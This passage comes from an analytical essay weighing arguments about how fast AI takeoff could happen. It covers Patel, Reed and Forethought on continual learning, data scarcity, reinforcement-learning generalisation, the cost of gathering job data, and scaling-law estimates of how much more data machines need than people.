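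Patel expects such a system to have diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see much of importance that the others had missed. He guesses that the gains might follow a power law in the number of agents, where each equal percentage gain requires multiplying the number of agents by the same factor.

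Patel gives no exponent, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the central model's shortfall from expert skill is proportional to *n*^−0.3, where *n* is the number of agents it learns from. Every tenfold increase in agents then halves the shortfall. If the shortfall is instead proportional to *n*^−0.1, halving it takes a thousandfold increase.

| Agents in the job | Shortfall remaining, exponent 0.3 | Shortfall remaining, exponent 0.1 |
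|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6% | 25% |

With the exponent of 0.3, a thousand agents remove about 87% of the shortfall, and the next 999,000 remove only about 11 more percentage points. Those last points may still matter a great deal, because an employer can replace a worker with AI only once the AI handles the rare cases too.

Even with diminishing returns within each job, AI agents could still learn quickly across the whole economy. On the same assumption, a million agents spread evenly over a thousand occupations would remove 87% of the shortfall in each. A developer that already had the agents, and customers willing to employ them, could make large gains in many occupations at once.

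The formula also leaves out time, which provides a better argument for a gradual takeoff. Suppose an agent advises a company on its prices and the results take a year to come in. A thousand agents at a thousand companies would produce a thousand results, but still only after a year. If each useful experiment depends on the results of the last, ten rounds of learning take ten years, however many copies the developer runs. Where feedback arrives within a day, as it might in customer support, ten rounds take less than two weeks. Transformer gives the extreme example of AI that might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

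### Reed's argument that the data do not exist

Reed argues more narrowly that AI may well automate AI research, but that superintelligence in other fields would not quickly follow. His essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. An AI that improved itself in isolation would score higher on the laboratory's tests, but those scores would become a worse and worse measure of what it could do elsewhere.

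Reed starts from the premise that skill needs practice. If models were simply accumulating general intelligence, their abilities should rise together, but they remain very uneven. Few people in 2016 would have predicted a machine that could beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but be far from able to practise law. He attributes this unevenness to what the training data happen to cover, and sees no reason for it to disappear once AI does the research.

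He then argues that for most tasks the necessary data do not exist, at least in a form developers can use. The internet is full of descriptions and advice, but it rarely records the steps of doing a job. Programming is the main exception, because the text people left online is the work itself. For most other jobs, he says, training a language model is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that getting AI programming this far without the internet would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most jobs are still where programming would have been without it.

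Reed argues that a more efficient learner would not help, because any gain in efficiency multiplied by zero data is still zero. He doubts, for example, that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would contribute most to Ukraine's war effort.

The last premise is that developers cannot simulate what is missing, partly because they would have no way to judge success. Reed says that human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automated graders accept on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix software bugs. If graders make this many mistakes in programming, an AI trying to improve its successor's political skills would have even less reliable feedback. Games such as Go avoid this problem because each one ends in a clear result. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that real work is too complex for the little signal it provides.

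The other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek and, as Reed notes, from Ludwig von Mises before him. People reveal what they want through their choices, and they have not yet chosen among products that do not exist. No simulator can supply this information, however intelligent it is, because the information does not exist until a product reaches the market. Reed calls this part of the argument speculative. He compares the isolated AI to himself planning for weeks before a twelve-hour board game, when the other players will ruin his plan within minutes.

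Reed credits earlier versions of the view to Patel and to Herbie Bradley, who warned in a series of posts against modelling "AI labs as a black box separate from the world".

### Where the premises hold

The premises are weakest for tasks where a computer can check the answer. For example, a program can verify a formal proof without real-world data, so a model can generate its own problems and practise indefinitely. Other work depends more on the outside world.

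| Task | What counts as success | Can a data centre check it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | A valid proof | Yes |
| Fix a software bug | The tests pass and the maintainers accept the change | Only the tests |
| Launch a consumer product | People buy it | No, though past sales give some guidance |
| Find a medicine that slows ageing | People age more slowly | No, and the answer may take decades |

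AI research belongs near the second row. Much of it consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results, and the people who know how to do it work in the same building. Reed told Transformer that a shortage of data would slow AI research too, because it includes skills such as choosing promising experiments and running huge computing clusters. His point about clusters is reasonable, but a laboratory gains experience with these skills every day from its own operations. His essay also makes an exception for programming and some marketing, communications and legal work, where an AI company can be its own customer.

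The Hayekian argument is strongest for products and politics, where success depends on other people's choices. It matters less in engineering or biology. Whether a drone flies does not depend on anyone's preferences, although somebody still has to build and test it. Even for products, designers use what they know about earlier ones to narrow the options, then test a few on customers. An AI could do the same, and would need the market mainly for those tests.

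A larger problem with the premise about zero data is that people regularly start jobs for which they have no data, as the restaurant owners in Byrnes's example do. They manage because they have a lifetime of related experience and start getting data on the first day. Patel quotes another of Byrnes's examples, skilled immigrants, who integrate into a new economy almost immediately. Reed is right that a learner needs some contact with the job, but how much depends on its sample efficiency. An AI that needed a month in each new job would produce a very different takeoff from one that needed a century's worth of records, even though both would start with no data.

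People do get better with years in a job, and employers pay more for experience, so this comparison weakens the premise that skill needs practice but doesn't refute it. General ability gets a newcomer to basic competence quickly, but expertise takes longer. Reed's best reply is that he doubts automated researchers could tell a good continual-learning algorithm from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This raises a separate question, whether an efficient learner developed in a data centre would work outside it.

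Developers might also create the experience themselves instead of relying on customers. An AI company could build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras. Reed thinks this is quite possible but would be expensive and slow. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC recorded and narrated their work, he told Transformer, a developer would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and people would still have to learn how to use such data. He expects obstacles like these to lengthen the takeoff by several years. Self-driving cars are a precedent for this kind of delay. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare their development to AlphaZero's, but say it has taken decades instead of hours because safety limits how quickly each round of learning can happen. Few office jobs carry the same physical danger, so the delay may be shorter for office work.

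### Whether reinforcement learning carries over to untrained tasks

Reed concedes that he would be wrong about much of this if reinforcement learning generalised well, but says AI companies have not shown that it does. Research findings from 2025 and 2026 are mixed.

The results closest to his view come from training on a narrow set of tasks. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), Hu, Zhu and colleagues compared many openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and also trained models on single fields. Both approaches showed large gains on tasks similar to the training tasks, but gains elsewhere were inconsistent and could vanish in fields that call for a different pattern of reasoning. The Chinese developer DeepSeek found something similar in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), where reinforcement learning in programming and search alone brought no improvement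 on three tests of using other software tools.

By contrast, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says that gains from practice on more than 100,000 programming tasks carried over to other work by AI agents, maths and general reasoning. The two developers used different models and tests, so their reports do not strictly contradict each other. Xiaomi was also assessing its own product, and maths, like programming, has checkable answers.

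Variety seems to help more than realism. A model that DeepSeek trained only on a wide range of synthetic tasks improved substantially on the same three tests where training on programming and search had not helped. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that skills transferred well from easy to hard tasks within one environment but less well to unfamiliar environments. Training in several environments improved transfer to unfamiliar ones. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that Sokoban, a simple puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared models for a simulated science laboratory better than a more realistic simulation of household tasks did. The paper recommends training in environments that contain a lot of information and require complex planning, whether or not they resemble the eventual job.

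Training on synthetic tools can even compare well with training on data based on real ones. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on synthetic tools that did not appear in either of two tests.

| Training | BFCL v3 score | ACEBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.5 | 53.0 |
| Imitation of 1.5 million examples based on real-world tools | 59.5 | 48.8 |
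| Reinforcement learning on synthetic tools | 59.9 | 59.3 |
| Both | 62.1 | 61.8 |

Synthetic practice raised both scores, while imitating the examples based on real tools lowered one of them. The gains were modest, and combining the two did best. These results are evidence against a blanket claim that simulated practice fails. But the tests are artificial, with a fixed set of tools and an automatic scorer, so they cannot show whether the model would satisfy an actual customer, which is what Reed's argument is about.

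The case for a gradual takeoff is somewhat stronger for work that people have to judge. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training on checkable answers with training on open-ended conversation, scored by a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer). Training on checkable answers improved reasoning, but its benefit to conversation levelled off far below what training on conversation achieved. Training on conversation also produced large gains in reasoning and programming. So practice on maths and code does not replace information about what people want. However, the reward model itself simulates human preferences, and it worked well enough to train on. Preferences about answers in a chat may still be much easier to predict than preferences about products nobody has seen.

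Models struggle in unfamiliar settings even when they can practise in them directly. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) trained models on puzzles it classed as outside their pretraining, including Sokoban and Sudoku. After training, a model's single most likely attempt succeeded slightly more often, but the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed fell. Practice made the models a little more reliable at what they could already do but worse at finding anything new. This fits the earlier observation that reinforcement learning needs some initial chance of success.

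Some of the training's effects are nonetheless general. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) identified internal features of trained models that seemed responsible for transfer, then tested them on logic and physical common sense tasks that had not been used to find them. The trained models did worse on these tasks when the features were switched off, and the original models did better when the same features were strengthened.

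These results are strong evidence that models improve at more than the tasks they practise, but they give little reason to expect that practice on code alone would produce a good manager or salesperson. Patel's inference depends on whether a model that has practised in many environments needs less experience to learn the next job, and the results only measure how well a trained model scores on new tasks.

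### Slow progress before human-like learners, very large effects after

Patel calls himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". In December 2025 he expected developers to make significant progress on continual learning by 2030 and to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but not to have automated all knowledge work. He also distrusted forecasts that assume reinforcement learning will improve with scale as steadily as pretraining has, since reinforcement learning had no comparable public trend. He cited Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times as much computation to produce an improvement as large as one generation of GPT models.

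His caution applies only until AI can learn as humans do. He expects AGI within "the next decade or two", and thinks people underestimate its effects because they imagine more of today's systems instead of billions of human-like minds that can copy and merge what they learn. He also expects AI's impact to rise sharply when models match the most capable people, because those people contribute a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work.

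Patel also doesn't think companies would be slow to adopt such AI. Hiring a person is risky because employers cannot easily tell good candidates from bad ones, but a company could run another copy of an AI it had already tested. The copy could read the company's messages and files within minutes. Patel thinks people who attribute AI's limited use outside programming to the slow spread of new technology are making excuses for abilities the models lack.

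Patel's view differs somewhat from Reed's, although Reed cites him as an ally and also thinks the world will almost certainly look very different in 50 years. Reed expects deployment to be laborious and expensive, which would slow progress. If AGI could join a company as easily as Patel believes, it could gather experience across the whole economy soon after it appeared. Forethought accepts that scarce data would slow an intelligence explosion but still expects progress to keep accelerating. Patel's argument is therefore mainly a reason to expect takeoff to start later. For takeoff to also last many years, AI would have to keep learning slowly after it reached human level, or the most important lessons would have to come from work whose results take years to arrive.

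## The view that AI will first find an efficient learner, then learn each job

Forethought agrees with gradualists that today's models need enormous amounts of data and that reinforcement learning still seems to carry over poorly to new tasks. But it expects automated researchers to find a far more efficient way of learning first. AI would then use that method to learn the economy's jobs, which Forethought doesn't expect today's models to do. Forethought's Tom Davidson defends this view against Reed in Transformer.

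### Three phases and three kinds of shortage

In the first of three phases, developers keep scaling up their models until AIs match people at AI research. The second is a software intelligence explosion inside a data centre, in which AI becomes far better at AI research, though perhaps not at much else. In the third, broad deployment, AI learns thousands of separate fields from data about each one. The phases would overlap, and without an explosion the last two would largely merge.

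A shortage of data could slow any of them. Forethought, crediting Herbie Bradley, distinguishes three kinds of shortage: quantity, quality and coverage. A developer short of quantity needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as more pages like Wikipedia's. A developer short of quality needs better demonstrations of skills that its data already cover. A developer short of coverage has data that leave out a skill entirely. For example, it may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built one.

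| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling until parity | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining | Little data shows good judgement about research |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not a significant limit | Harder to improve above the level of top experts | New techniques have no human writing behind them |
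| Broad deployment | Small, if AI learns from as little as people do | Small, if AI can learn from messy data as people do | AI companies start with no data on most jobs |

The second phase does not require a growing supply of data because better software drives the explosion, and better software achieves the same ability with less computation and less data. With the stock of chips roughly fixed, a developer could not keep training on ten times as much data anyway. Researchers need to run many experiments, but they can use the same data in each. They cannot reuse computing power in this way, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats that as a separate objection.

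Because AI research happens inside the laboratory, developers can respond when their AIs are weak at some part of it. They can study the mistakes, have the AIs think for a long time to write good demonstrations, and build environments for practicing the weak skill. Human experts could help with all of this until fairly late in the intelligence explosion.

### Techniques that nobody has written about

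Forethought says the explosion starts at AI-human parity. It guesses that people and AIs working together at that point might supply ten times as much research effort as people alone, because each would do what the other is bad at. If effort accounts for about half of research progress and computing power for the rest, ten times the effort would make software progress roughly three times as fast (√10). Overall AI progress, which also depends on adding chips, would be about twice as fast.

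At parity with human researchers, AI would make up for its weaknesses with its strengths. It would be faster, more numerous and better read, but would probably still need much more data to learn anything new. Today's models understand the Transformer design because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it; the original paper alone would not have been enough. When AI first invents a replacement, no such material will exist. AI might then be worse than people at working with its own inventions, and fall back below parity.

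Forethought calls this disadvantage the "paradigm tax". Discovering an idea is easier than understanding it deeply. Physicists, for example, understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917. AI could write up its discovery for the next model to read, but a few papers would not replace a large literature. It would have to produce many varied examples, and current models often learn less from synthetic data than from human data. A company could avoid the disadvantage by sticking to familiar techniques, but then it would miss some of the best ideas.

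People also have to learn new techniques, and nobody has long experience with a recent one. An AI that learned efficiently could read everything about a technique and practise it in thousands of copies at once, so this weakness might eventually become a strength. The weakness would hold AI back most early on, when AI still learned much as it does today.

### Data above the level of top experts

The other slowdown is in data quality. Developers have improved their data by removing bad text and, increasingly, by paying skilled people to demonstrate their work. OpenAI's "Project Mercury", for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Both methods rely on skills that people already have. Once AI is better than the experts, somebody has to create better examples from scratch.

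Forethought expects this to be harder but possible. Tasks are often easier to set and check than to solve, so human experts already build practice environments for problems they could not solve themselves. A model that succeeds in these environments produces better data than any person could have supplied. AI could also think about a problem for a long time, then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. This takes a lot of computation, whereas a human expert can write the answer down.

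The effect may be small. In some fields developers have been working close to the level of top experts for a while, and if progress there has not slowed, getting close to that level cannot have been much of an obstacle. Forethought thinks this is plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. It also considers the possibility that data get steadily harder to improve as they approach the experts' level. Past growth would then already reflect that difficulty, and progress could speed up once AI had passed that level. Forethought leans towards the less favourable possibility, that progress slows once, when the supply of human skill runs out.

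### When a handicap stops acceleration

Forethought argues that neither slowdown would stop progress from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage of data makes each step take 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

This is correct for any constant handicap, but not for one that grows. The table starts from a series in which each step takes two-thirds as long as the one before.

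| Step | No handicap (months) | Every step 50% longer | Handicap grows by half at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8 | 18 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 18 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 18 |
| Total if the series continues forever | 36 | 54 | No limit |

In the last column, the handicap multiplies the length of the first step by 1.5, the second by 2.25 and the third by about 3.4. This exactly cancels the acceleration, so every step takes 18 months.

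More generally, if each step without the handicap would take a fraction *q* of the previous step's time, progress accelerates as long as the handicap grows by a factor of less than 1/*q* per step. In the table, *q* is two-thirds, so the handicap has to grow by half at each step to stop the acceleration. In Forethought's example, *q* is a quarter, so the handicap would have to quadruple. But if *q* were 0.95, growth of just over 5% per step would be enough. The argument is therefore safest if the explosion would be powerful without the handicap, which depends more on the returns to research than on data.

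Progress can also accelerate and still take much longer. If the handicap in the table grew by 20% at each step, each step would still be shorter than the last, but together they would take 72 months, twice the original total.

As AI invents things that people haven't written about, human writing becomes less useful to it. This handicap seems likely to grow until the writing no longer helps at all, and then stay constant. Forethought goes further and expects the paradigm tax to disappear once AI can master ideas that are absent from human data. That depends on AI having become a much better learner by then.

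Making better data could take more computing power with each generation of AI. The amount need not rise much if a computer can check each result with little computation. But judging whether a new line of research is promising may take a larger experiment each time, and those experiments would compete with other work for the same chips. Transformer cites guesses that AI companies already use around 20% of their computing power to generate data. If that share rose to 60%, everything else would have to run on half as much computing power as before. The handicap would stay constant after a single rise like this, but it would grow if the share rose with every generation.

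Forethought would be surprised if the two slowdowns together made the explosion take more than twice as long. It gives no calculation for this figure and no measurements of how the cost of data changes from one generation to the next.

### Whether the learner would work outside the data centre

After the explosion, an AI company would have AI systems that were superb at AI research but had seen little of most other jobs. Retraining them with today's methods would take far too much data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he also agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. A developer that solved both problems could release an AI that learned jobs while doing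 them, without having to teach it each job first.

Forethought expects AI to learn at least as efficiently as people by the end of the intelligence explosion. It is unsure whether better training from scratch would be enough. The improvement might instead come from better in-context learning, synthetic data, or a huge parallel search for a new approach. Only some combination of these has to work. In a fast explosion, though, researchers would develop the new learner almost entirely on digital tasks, many of them simulated.

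Forethought responds to doubts about this by arguing that a learning algorithm can work in a new field even when a network trained with it does not. AlphaZero's algorithm can learn chess or Go, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go. Similarly, a physicist who cannot practice medicine could have learned it with the same brain. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it also worked for images, audio and robot control. So the poor performance of trained models on unfamiliar tasks, which gradualists often cite, is not good evidence about how well a new learning algorithm would do in a new field.

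The distinction is sound, but the examples show only that an algorithm can learn in a new field. Forethought also needs to show that it can do so from little data. AlphaZero's games all have exact rules and take little compute to simulate. Robotics companies can use Transformers too, but *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that even millions of hours of demonstrations have not taught robots to do complex, open-ended work.

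A learner that needs few examples has to fill the gaps with assumptions, and assumptions that suit one kind of task may not suit another. If researchers choose the algorithm that does best on digital tasks, it may depend on features those tasks share, such as quick feedback or the chance to start again.

Being able to restart a task matters a good deal in current training. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says AI has been slow to learn to use ordinary websites, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. One reason he gives is that Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same checkout. Developers therefore have to build copies of websites, which takes a lot of labour. They cannot copy a court case or an election campaign and run it a thousand times.

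#### What evolution shows

Reed is skeptical of a continual learner built without real problems, noting that evolution had a diverse set of them to work with. Forethought draws the opposite lesson from evolution, arguing that if a blind process produced a brain whose abilities transferred from the savannah to mathematics and office work, companies that deliberately test for transfer should do better.

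Neither argument settles the matter. The savannah was a real environment, full of physical danger and other people, so it fits Reed's description of what a learner needs. People then went from that environment to abstract work, whereas AI would have to go from abstract work to real environments. People's success at modern jobs also makes the brain look somewhat better at transfer than it is, because people designed those jobs for other people to learn. But people also learned quantum mechanics, which nobody designed to be easy.

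#### How much real work a test would need

Forethought proposes that researchers develop a learner on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and on a few real tasks, and repeat until they find one that transfers. They might develop it on programming and maths, for example, then see how quickly it learns the game *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. AIs could also build virtual tasks that closely resemble real jobs.

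This is a good answer to the strong form of Reed's argument, because comparing two learners takes far less real work than mastering every job. Suppose a new learner is better than the old one at 65% of real jobs. Researchers would need to try both on about 85 randomly chosen jobs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. An AI company could arrange that many trials with willing customers or inside its own business.

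At a month per trial, five rounds of improvement would still take at least five months. For the slowest jobs, researchers would have to trust that success on shorter tasks carried over. The problem Reed raises therefore seems likely to add months to the search for a learner that works in most jobs, and possibly much longer for the slowest kinds of work.

### Whether a poor learner could invent a good one

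All this assumes that automated researchers can find the efficient learner, which Patel doubts because they would lack a child's ability to learn. In June 2026 he said the laboratories' plan depends on whether automated researchers can do this, and he promised to address the question in a later post. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, which followed, does not settle it. He discussed it in August 2026 in a debate with Greenblatt about recursive self-improvement on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*).

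The main reply is that being good at research and learning from little data are different abilities. Language models became good at programming, though they needed vastly more examples than any human programmer. They may become good at AI research in the same way. Greenblatt points out that developers can train a model directly on small research tasks, such as training another model about the size of GPT-2 on eight chips, and score it on how well the small model performs.

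Such training can even reward an AI for inventing better learners. Patel himself suggested a task in which the AI has to build a program that improves as it replays a video game, by whatever method works. The AI would be scored on how well the program learned, and would not have to learn that way itself.

Greenblatt also thinks machine learning suits AI better than mathematics does, even though AI has already made striking progress in mathematics. A researcher trying to train a model twice as fast can tell when she is halfway to her goal, while a mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is nearly finished. Improvements in machine learning also tend to add up without interfering with each other.

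Patel was less sure about new ideas. AI has found proofs and counterexamples, but nothing comparable to the invention of group theory, a whole field of mathematics. He said an idea like scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and data, would be hard to reward directly. Greenblatt replied that scaling laws are easy to explain once found, and that progress in machine learning depends mostly on getting many small details right. He thinks researchers could probably have used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-3 to reason, with interesting results in maths, if they had scaled up the training and done it well.

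Patel asked why the many people working on reasoning in 2022 had not succeeded sooner. Greenblatt blamed several things, including bugs and a shortage of computing power. More computing power lets researchers succeed even when they get some details wrong. This explanation supports his side less well, because chips would still be scarce in a software intelligence explosion. He answers that a huge increase in skilled labour would help anyway, especially if the AIs had intuitions as good as those of the best human researchers.

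Those intuitions may depend on both data efficiency and continual learning. A reader's comment on Forethought's article suggests that acceleration could be difficult or impossible until AI learns roughly as efficiently as people do. Researchers need good judgement about which experiments to run, and they have to keep updating it from a few recent results as the field changes. An AI that learned slowly would have poor judgement about techniques it had just invented, even though its judgement about older ones would be excellent.

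Combined with the paradigm tax, this could become circular, because AI would need efficient learning to continue the research that would find it. Inherited knowledge may be enough if an efficient learner takes a few improvements to familiar methods, but if it takes a series of unfamiliar ideas, AI could fall below parity before finding one. Reed told Transformer that new paradigms are "precisely the kind of thing" at which an automated researcher would be weaker.

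The laboratory would still have its human researchers, though. Forethought expects them to keep doing the parts of the work for which little data exists, because their advantage over AI would be greatest there. A few hundred people choosing research directions for a million AIs might progress more slowly than Forethought hopes, but much faster than they do alone. The circle would stop the research completely only if human judgement were of no use for the new techniques either.

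Evolution is also a counterexample to the strongest form of Patel's objection. It produced a child's ability to learn without having any such ability itself, so an inventor does not need to have the abilities of what it invents. But evolution needed an immense number of trials over hundreds of millions of years, so it doesn't show how quickly AI could do the same.

After the debate, Patel wrote that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that about six years of AI progress could plausibly happen within a year of human-level AI. Greenblatt's own median estimate was four or five years of progress in that year. Patel's change of view is notable because he had long been sceptical, but it came from an argument, not a new experiment.

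### Gathering the data for each job

An AI company with an efficient learner would still need to give it some experience of each job. Forethought suggests having 1,000 people in a job record their screens and wear cameras for four months. This would produce about 333 person-years of recordings, which Forethought rounds down to 300. That would be plenty for an AI that learned as efficiently as a person, since it is more experience than thirty people get in their first ten years in the job.

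No recording would follow anything for longer than four months, so AI might see a thousand product launches at different stages but never connect an early decision with its result two years later. AI would probably also need supervised practice, just as apprentices learn a lot by observing but still have to make some of their own mistakes.

Doing this for 1,000 occupations would involve a million people. At around 170 working hours a month and the $150 an hour that OpenAI reportedly paid bankers, each occupation would cost about $100 million, and all 1,000 would cost about $100 billion. The actual cost might be much lower, because these people would already be earning a salary for the work. AI would be slower to learn skills specific to one role, because it would have to shadow the only person who does that role.

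The estimate depends heavily on the efficient learner being developed first. Transformer reports that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods. Reed's prediction that the first attempt to learn from TSMC's recordings would fail is therefore reasonable for a system like today's, but less convincing for one that could learn from messy experience as a new employee does.

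#### Why companies might refuse

Many companies depend on knowledge their competitors lack and would not want an AI company to sell it to everyone. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Reed thinks owners of such data have far more power than they realise and should use it.

Forethought replies that the AI company could simply pay. AI trained on a company's data might be worth much more across the economy than that company could earn from the data, so the AI company could offer more than the company's expected future profits, perhaps in its own shares. Some chief executives would still refuse because they want to run their own business, and others might hold out for a better price.

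Forethought illustrates holding out with three imaginary sandwich companies that earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company, now the scarce resource, takes $4 of that. The two sellers are left with at most $1 between them, so no pair wants to sell. A deal among all three is also unstable, because at least one company would get $3 or less and could get $4 by holding out.

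An all-or-nothing offer would solve the problem in this example. If the AI company bought only when all three companies agreed, a company that refused would go back to earning $1, so each would do better by accepting $3. Such an offer would be much harder to arrange among hundreds of companies, and Forethought is unsure how realistic the example is.

In a simpler arrangement, the AI company would train a separate version of its AI on the customer's data that only that customer could use, so each company would keep its advantage. Forethought expects such deals because both sides gain, although AI would learn more slowly than if it could combine data from many companies.

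Even these deals could fail if customers don't trust the AI company to keep its promises, or if employees refuse to train their own replacements. Forethought is less worried about legal barriers, because companies already share sensitive data with cloud providers under standard contracts, training could run on the customer's own computers, and AI could remove protected information. It accepts that heavily regulated industries might face real delays.

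Competition would wear down much of this resistance, because once one company in an industry had adopted AI successfully, its rivals would struggle to hold out. Reed suggests that AI companies might also take over one industry at a time by running businesses themselves, and the threat of this might persuade a reluctant company to sell.

Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. If the explosion would otherwise take a year, and the shortage of data doubled that, the whole process would take about three years from parity. The guess does not cover schools, courts or government departments, where no competition would force anyone to hand over data and AI might start work much later.

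## How much more data machines need than people

Forethought expects AI to become an efficient learner. How much AI must improve to do so depends on how far today's models lag behind people, and that gap varies enormously with what one counts as data.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years, at 16 waking hours a day, this comes to 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million. He says frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he puts the ratio at "close to a million". That is at the upper end of his range, since 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total, 100 trillion is 500,000 times, and a full million would take 200 trillion. Published figures for openly available models are lower. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens and Alibaba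 trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion, which are 75,000 and 180,000 times the person's total. Tokens are a little shorter than words on average, so counting in words would lower all these ratios by perhaps a quarter.

Breadth of knowledge explains only part of the gap. A frontier model knows far more facts than any person, and some of the extra text goes into learning them, but models also do badly when trained on only as much language as a child encounters. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on several passes over 100 million tokens. It answered 38% of a set of easy multiple-choice science questions correctly, where guessing would get 25%. A teenager who has encountered twice as much language would do much better.

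### Driving and robots

Patel also contrasts a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice with the data behind Waymo's and Tesla's cars. He says that even if the teenager's 16 years of physical experience count as training, the companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Waymo's cars have driven themselves about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have covered about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At an assumed 25 miles an hour, those distances take about 8 million and 400 million hours.

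His third example is controlling a robot remotely, which people learn within hours but AI has not mastered after millions of hours of demonstrations.

| Skill | Machine's experience | Ratio to a person's practice | Ratio to a person's whole waking life so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (Waymo) | 8 million hours | 400,000 | About 90 |
| Driving (Tesla) | 400 million hours | 20 million | About 4,300 |
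| Operating a robot | At least 2 million hours | Hundreds of thousands | At least 20 |

Patel's range fits Tesla but not Waymo's road mileage. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and counting those would bring it close to the range. Mileage is only a rough guide, since the companies don't have to train on every mile. The driving model must also fit on the car's computer, which has 16 gigabytes of memory in recent Teslas, and small models need more data than large ones to reach the same level. If anything, the robot ratio is too low, because the robots have not yet matched the person.

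The last column also understates the gap between machines and people, because it counts childhood as training for driving. Nobody has a general learning algorithm that could spend 16 years watching videos and playing in simulated worlds, then learn to drive in 20 hours.

### Whether a bigger model would be enough

Larger models learn more from each token. Patel estimates that the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, while frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is worth about one parameter, perhaps models could match human data efficiency just by growing.

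A formula published in 2022 by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind makes it possible to test this. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that came with it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data.

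Let *k* be the size error divided by the data error. An infinitely large model has no size error, so it can reach the same loss with a data error 1 + *k* times as large. Since the data error is B/D^β, the model needs only 1/(1 + *k*)^(1/β) of the original data. The saving is therefore a factor of

(1 + *k*)^(1/β)

Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so with a fixed amount of computation, a developer can make a model 1% larger by using about 1% less data. When the model makes the best use of that computation, this trade no longer changes the loss, so α times the size error equals β times the data error, and *k* = β/α. With the 2022 exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, *k* is about 0.82 and the saving is about 8.5-fold. Patel's figure is about 10.

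Developers often use a smaller model and more data than this balance recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) puts the recommended amount at about 20 tokens per parameter and current practice at up to 2,000. With the same total computation, a model trained on *m* times the recommended tokens per parameter uses √*m* times as many tokens and has √*m* times fewer parameters. This multiplies *k* by *m*^((α+β)/2), so an infinitely large model would save more data.

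| Tokens per parameter, relative to the optimum | *k* | Saving, 2022 exponents | Saving, corrected exponents | Gap left from 50,000–500,000 (2022 exponents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 8.5-fold | 7-fold | 5,900–59,000 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 34-fold | 28-fold | 1,500–15,000 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 200-fold | 160-fold | 250–2,500 |

The corrected exponents come from Besiroglu and colleagues, who in 2024 found errors in the original fit and re-estimated α and β at about 0.35 and 0.37. Their correction lowers the savings slightly but doesn't change the conclusion. The large saving in the last row comes mostly from undoing a choice to use extra data, but it is still a saving relative to the data actually used to train such models.

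A model the size of the brain would save less data than an infinitely large one. Under the 2022 exponents, 20 times as many parameters would cut the data needed by about 4.5-fold for a balanced model, or about 60-fold for one trained on 100 times the recommended number of tokens, both far short of 50,000-fold.

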